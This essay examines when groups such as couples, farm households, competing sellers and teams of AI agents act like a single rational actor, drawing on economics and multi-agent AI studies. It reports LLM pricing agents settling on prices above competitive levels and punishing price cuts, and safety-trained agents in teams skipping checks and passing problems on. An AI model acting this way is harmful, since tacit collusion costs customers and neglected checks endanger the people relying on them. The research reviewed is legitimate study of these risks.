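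In a single round, o1's choice gives it the best result whatever the other agents do, but a group of agents that all choose this way does worse.

Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025), GPT-4 played a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. It was poor at taking turns, but coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), groups of agents shared resources, such as fish in a lake, that would run out if they took too much. Only the most capable models of the time kept the resource from running out, and even they often failed. Groups lasted longer when the agents considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

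These results fit together if reasoning helps agents identify what is in their interest. Reasoning should then increase cooperation in repeated games where restraint is rewarded later, as it does among people with higher test scores, and reduce cooperation in one-round games. The free-riding in Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since players there could gain from sustained cooperation. Either those models did not plan far enough ahead, or they did not predict that the others would contribute.

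Scarcity may also affect whether greater capability helps. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven models repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Whether greater sophistication helped or harmed the group depended on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. But the models, which included GPT-2, were tiny by current standards and did not know how many others there were, so this is weak evidence about agents that know how many rivals they have and can talk to them.

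### What stronger models would change

By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken all the models in these experiments, so the error rates are probably out of date. Liang and Xu's flagship models already avoided loss-making supply contracts, and stronger models should also get better at contracts with many terms. In AgenticPay, the three proprietary models captured more surplus than the two open ones, and better reasoning should help agents infer what someone wants from their offers. But two stronger agents may still miss trades that depend on private information.

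Greater capability seems less likely to settle how the gains are divided. One owner can get better terms by upgrading to a stronger model, but if the other owner does the same, much of that advantage should disappear. The split would then depend on how patient the agents are, how their developers trained them and what their owners told them to demand. Restraint also depends on incentives. An agent that works only for its owner has no reason to leave fish in the lake for others unless they can reward it for doing so, punish it for taking too much, or bind it to an agreement.

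## Seen from outside, which real groups look like one actor?

Someone watching a family, an industry or a team of AI agents sees only what the group does, unlike a laboratory experimenter. The observer has to judge whether one fixed set of preferences could explain the group's choices. Economists first developed such tests for individual shoppers.

### Testing a shopping list

Suppose Ann wants only books, Ben wants only wine, and they share a budget of $12 a week. In the first week, a book costs $2 and a bottle of wine costs $1. Ann has more say, so they buy 5 books and 2 bottles. In the second week, the prices are swapped and Ben has more say, so they buy 2 books and 5 bottles.

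A single shopper with fixed tastes would not have made both choices. Each week, the basket not chosen would have cost only $9, so such a shopper must have preferred the first basket in the first week and the second basket in the second week. Economists call this way of inferring preferences from choices "revealed preference."

Ann and Ben wasted nothing in either week but ended up with less over the two weeks than they could have had, like the agents who bargained separately over the machine and the storeroom. If they had spent the first week's money on wine and the second week's on books, they would have had 12 of each instead of 7.

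The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if no chain of choices contradicts itself in this way, some utility function fits all the choices. But passing the test means little when there are few choices. Suppose Ann and Ben had chosen at random from all the baskets that cost exactly $12, including fractions of books and bottles. They would fail only if they bought more than 4 books in the first week and more than 4 bottles in the second, so they would pass eight times in nine. Over ten weeks, with five at each set of prices, they would still pass about a quarter of the time, and over twenty weeks about 3 percent. If prices never changed, a household that always spent its whole budget could not fail.

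Passing the test also doesn't show how a household makes decisions. As Rangel and Thomas (2020) point out in *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, a household can behave like one consumer because its members all want the same things or because one of them makes every decision. Partners with different tastes would also pass if their weights never changed.

### What prices do to a couple

Large surveys allow a finer test, called Slutsky symmetry after the economist Eugen Slutsky. Suppose the price of tea rises by a cent a cup, and a shopper gets just enough extra money to be as well off as before. If the shopper then drinks 3 more cups of coffee a year, a one-cent rise in the price of a cup of coffee, with the same kind of compensation, must lead the shopper to drink 3 more cups of tea a year.

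This follows from the cost of keeping the shopper equally well off. Raising a drink's price by one cent adds about a cent to this cost for every cup of it the shopper buys. If the price of tea rises first, the later rise in coffee adds 3 cents more, because the shopper has switched to 3 more cups of coffee. If the price of coffee rises first, the later rise in tea adds an extra cent for each cup of tea the shopper has switched to. The final prices are the same in both cases, so the total cost must be the same too, and the two switches must be equally large.

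A couple can break this rule because prices and incomes also affect what each partner could get without the other, which changes the weight each partner has in the couple's decisions. If a higher coffee price gives more weight to the partner who prefers tea, the couple buys more tea for that reason as well.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, showed that an efficient couple breaks symmetry only because prices can also affect its choices by changing one partner's weight relative to the other's. The extra effect of a price on a purchase is therefore how far the price moves the weight multiplied by how strongly the purchase responds to the weight.

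This limits the pattern of asymmetries. Any four goods on a longer shopping list form six pairs, and each pair has two responses that would be equal for a single shopper but can differ for a group. If two people decide efficiently, the gaps between responses in five of the pairs generally determine the gap in the sixth. With three decision-makers, the pattern can be more complicated, so researchers with data on enough goods can estimate how many people influence the decisions.

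Browning and Chiappori tested Canadian spending surveys for symmetry, a property that a single rational actor's spending should have. They rejected it for couples but not for people living alone. The result for singles makes it less likely that the couples failed only because the statistical model was wrong. The couples' data were still consistent with the pattern that efficient decisions by two people require.

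Rangel and Thomas applied the same test to a 2014 survey of farm households in Burkina Faso, in which some men have several wives. Their main sample had 4,664 households, and they divided spending into seven categories.

| Household | Smallest number of decision-makers that fits its purchases |
|---|---|
| Headed by a woman alone | 1 |
| One couple, no adult son at home | 2 |
| One couple with an adult son at home | 3 |
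| A man with more than one wife | 3 |

Purchases also varied with who owned the land. Transport took a larger share of spending when men owned more land, and a smaller share when women did. A single decision-maker with a given budget should buy the same things whichever spouse owns the land.

If two people decide efficiently, such effects must be proportional across goods. For example, if an extra hectare for the wife raises spending on cereals by 4 and lowers spending on transport by 2, then an extra hectare for the husband that lowers spending on cereals by 2 must raise spending on transport by 1. This is because both affect spending only by changing the same weight. Couples without other adults at home passed this test. Larger households failed it, as one would expect if more than two people had a say.

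These tests can miss inefficiency, especially when a survey measures responses to prices imprecisely. Rangel and Thomas also report that Dauphin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2018 using data from about 500 households in one province of Burkina Faso, although that survey had no price data.

### Who gets the manure?

A household can divide its spending efficiently and still waste resources when it earns its income. *Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household* (Udry, 1996) tests for such waste in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives often farm separate plots. In an efficient household, two plots with the same size, soil and crop should get the same care and produce the same harvest. Otherwise the family could grow more by moving labour or manure from one plot to the other, and share the gain.

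Udry used records from 1981 to 1983 for 150 households in six villages. Women's plots yielded about 30 percent less than similar plots planted by men in the same household with the same crop in the same year. Women's plots got less labour from men and children, and nearly all the manure went to men's plots.

Moving labour and fertiliser between these plots would have raised the output of the crops concerned by 5.89 percent on average. This is much less than 30 percent because each extra hour of labour adds less output than the one before. Suppose a plot's output is the square root of the hours worked on it. Two plots with 64 and 36 hours produce 8 and 6, a total of 14. With 50 hours each, they produce about 14.14, so a 25 percent difference in yield lowers total output by only 1 percent.

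Udry estimated that moving labour and fertiliser between households in the same village would have raised output by 13 percent. The households were not fully efficient, but they came closer than their villages to acting as one farmer.

A commitment problem may explain the loss. A wife could let her husband farm her land in return for part of the larger harvest, but she would then depend on his promise to share it. Udry suggests that giving a wife her own land is a way to guarantee her an income, and that the families had no financial asset that could do the same.

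Better soil on men's plots could also explain the difference. Udry argued against this because women's plots looked no worse in the features the survey recorded, and the gap remained on plots within 100 metres of the home. But the gap was absent in the poorest region he studied, and another, national survey showed inefficiency only near his villages.

Rangel and Thomas raised a stronger objection by applying the same method to plots owned by one person. They too found that women's plots were about a quarter less productive, but they also found that the plot each farmer listed last in the survey yielded 9.2 percent less than that farmer's other plots, after adjusting for crop and measured quality. A farmer doesn't have to bargain with anyone over their own plots, so the method probably misses differences in land that farmers know about. These differences may explain part of the gap between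 men's and women's plots, though that gap is much larger.

### Sellers who price like a monopolist

If two shops formed a perfect cartel, they would set the prices that one owner of both would choose. Economists can measure how close sellers come to this with an index:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (joint monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what the sellers earn when each sets its most profitable price for a single period, given the other's price. The index is 0 when the sellers earn competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a single owner would. An index of 1 is efficient only from the sellers' point of view, because their customers pay for the extra profit.

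In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tested pairs of programs that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it, and they later returned to the high price. But the programs needed long training to learn this.

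Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not talk to each other, and their instructions did not suggest collusion.

The agents had a reason to undercut each other. The demand formula implies that if one seller charges the joint monopoly price of 1.92, the other can earn about 41 in that period by charging 1.66, compared with 33.75 by matching the price. Undercutting would leave the first seller with only about 20.

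The table gives average results for the last 50 periods, with the index calculated from average profits.

| | Price | Profit per seller | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, reminded to protect profits | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4, reminded that undercutting sells more and told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, reminded that undercutting sells more | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
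| One owner of both | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

GPT-4 agents earned close to the joint monopoly profit when their instructions included a reminder to protect profits and didn't mention undercutting. GPT-5.2 agents earned less with the same reminder when Fish and colleagues tested them in February 2026, but they also had a different memory system.

High prices can make sellers look more unified than they are. If both GPT-5.2 agents had always charged their average price of 1.79, they would have earned about 32.5 each, which gives an index of 0.89. They earned much less because their prices varied. A single owner of both sellers would have kept both prices at 1.92. However, an index below 1 doesn't prove that both sellers could have gained, because they might have settled on prices that favoured one of them.

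The agents seem to have avoided cutting prices partly to avoid retaliation. Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer price cuts with their own cuts over several periods. A single owner of both shops would have nobody to retaliate against, so even a high index may come from two actors who restrain each other.

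Giving the agents different instructions made them easier to tell apart. When only one agent had the reminder about undercutting, it charged less than the other and earned more. Both still charged more than the competitive price.

Fish and colleagues also tested repeated auctions in which two GPT-4 agents valued the item equally and the winner paid its own bid. If both agents bid almost nothing and won equally often, each would average a profit of about half the item's value. Agents who were reminded that low bids cost less averaged 11.5 percent of the item's value, for an index of about 0.23. Agents who were reminded that high bids win more often averaged 0.6 percent, for an index of about 0.01.

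Outside the laboratory, researchers have found similar effects among German petrol stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites evidence that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This suggests the interaction between the programs mattered, although it doesn't show how close the stations came to acting as a joint monopoly.

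Sellers can charge high prices without having struck a bargain. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions may choose the same high price because they reason alike, and two shops with a common owner may follow the owner's policy. An observer could try to distinguish these cases by changing one seller's circumstances. If seller A's costs rose, a common owner would want to shift some sales to seller B. Two copies that had only learned the same habit might not shift them, and separate sellers would do so only if B compensated A or A expected something in return later.

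### Teams that share a goal

Many teams of AI agents don't set prices or earn profits, so researchers need another way to measure how unified they are. Christoph Riedl tried one in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). Groups of ten agents had to choose whole numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or each other's numbers, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

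Agents that all react the same way do badly at this task. Suppose the target is 50 and the total is 45. If all ten agents add 1, the total becomes 55, and if they all then subtract 1, it returns to 45. They would reach 50 if five of them added 1 and the other five kept their numbers the same, so it helps for agents to have different roles as well as a common aim.

Riedl measured such coordination with information theory, which quantifies how much one fact helps to predict another. Suppose a group's next move depends on whether two members just made the same choice. Knowing one member's choice doesn't help an observer predict the group's move, but an observer who knows both can predict it perfectly. Information available only from the combination is called synergy. If the two members always make the same choice, an observer learns as much from one as from both, and the information is redundant.

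Groups without special instructions showed strong synergy over time, but their members' choices were poorly aligned. Giving each agent a different personality produced stable differences between them. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do, their choices began to complement each other. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) adds that groups performed better only when their members both differed from one another and were integrated around a common goal.

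These measures can show that agents depend on each other, but not what they want. For example, two chess players' moves are closely related even though each wants the other to lose. Riedl's agents all had the same target, so the experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents with conflicting goals would settle on a common objective.

Even agents with compatible goals may not act like one agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that a team of individually safety-trained agents could act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member does less because others could act instead. Agents in teams made fewer checks and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

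The idea comes from research on bystanders, who may be slower to help in an emergency when other people are present. This effect can outweigh the advantage of having more agents. For example, an agent working alone might check for a danger 90 percent of the time. If each of five agents in a team independently checks only 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of them checks is 83 percent.

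Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably solve the problem. Teams did better when one agent was in charge of safety, or when a coordinator published a safety specification for everyone.

### Are more intelligent entities more coherent?

A group may also fail to act like one rational actor because its members are themselves inconsistent. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, meaning that their behaviour is less consistent and more often undermines itself. He argued that acting only to maximise one utility function is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

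Sohl-Dickstein asked people to rank animals, humans, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence and, separately, by coherence. The entities they ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. If this is true of organisations, a group might look less like one actor as it becomes more capable.

The survey is weak evidence for this. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub doubts that it supports Sohl-Dickstein's conclusions, and points out that Sohl-Dickstein sent it to friends. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* says the survey's three questions about coherence mix at least two different ideas. People may also notice more contradictions in humans than in ants because they know more about what humans are trying to do.

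The ranking also can't separate intelligence from size. In an example from the same discussion, Google may be less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. But Google has also hired many people with different aims and responsibilities, which might have made it less coherent even if its abilities had stayed the same.

In 2026, Anthropic followed up the survey by measuring how AI models behave. Its researchers gave models the same task repeatedly and calculated how much of their error came from variation between attempts. If the right answer is 5, a model that always answers 7 is fully coherent in its error by this measure, because its answers don't vary. A model that answers 3 half the time and 7 the other half is right on average, so its error comes entirely from variation and is fully incoherent.

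The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error came from variation. A negotiating agent that pursues different things in different attempts may make deals that fit no fixed set of weights.

But a model can have a high share of incoherent error and still be very reliable. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model whose errors are tiny but come almost entirely from variation. That model would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. The measure also compares repeated attempts at one task, whereas the shopping test compares choices made under different conditions. A model could always give the same answer for a particular set of prices and still contradict itself when the prices changed.
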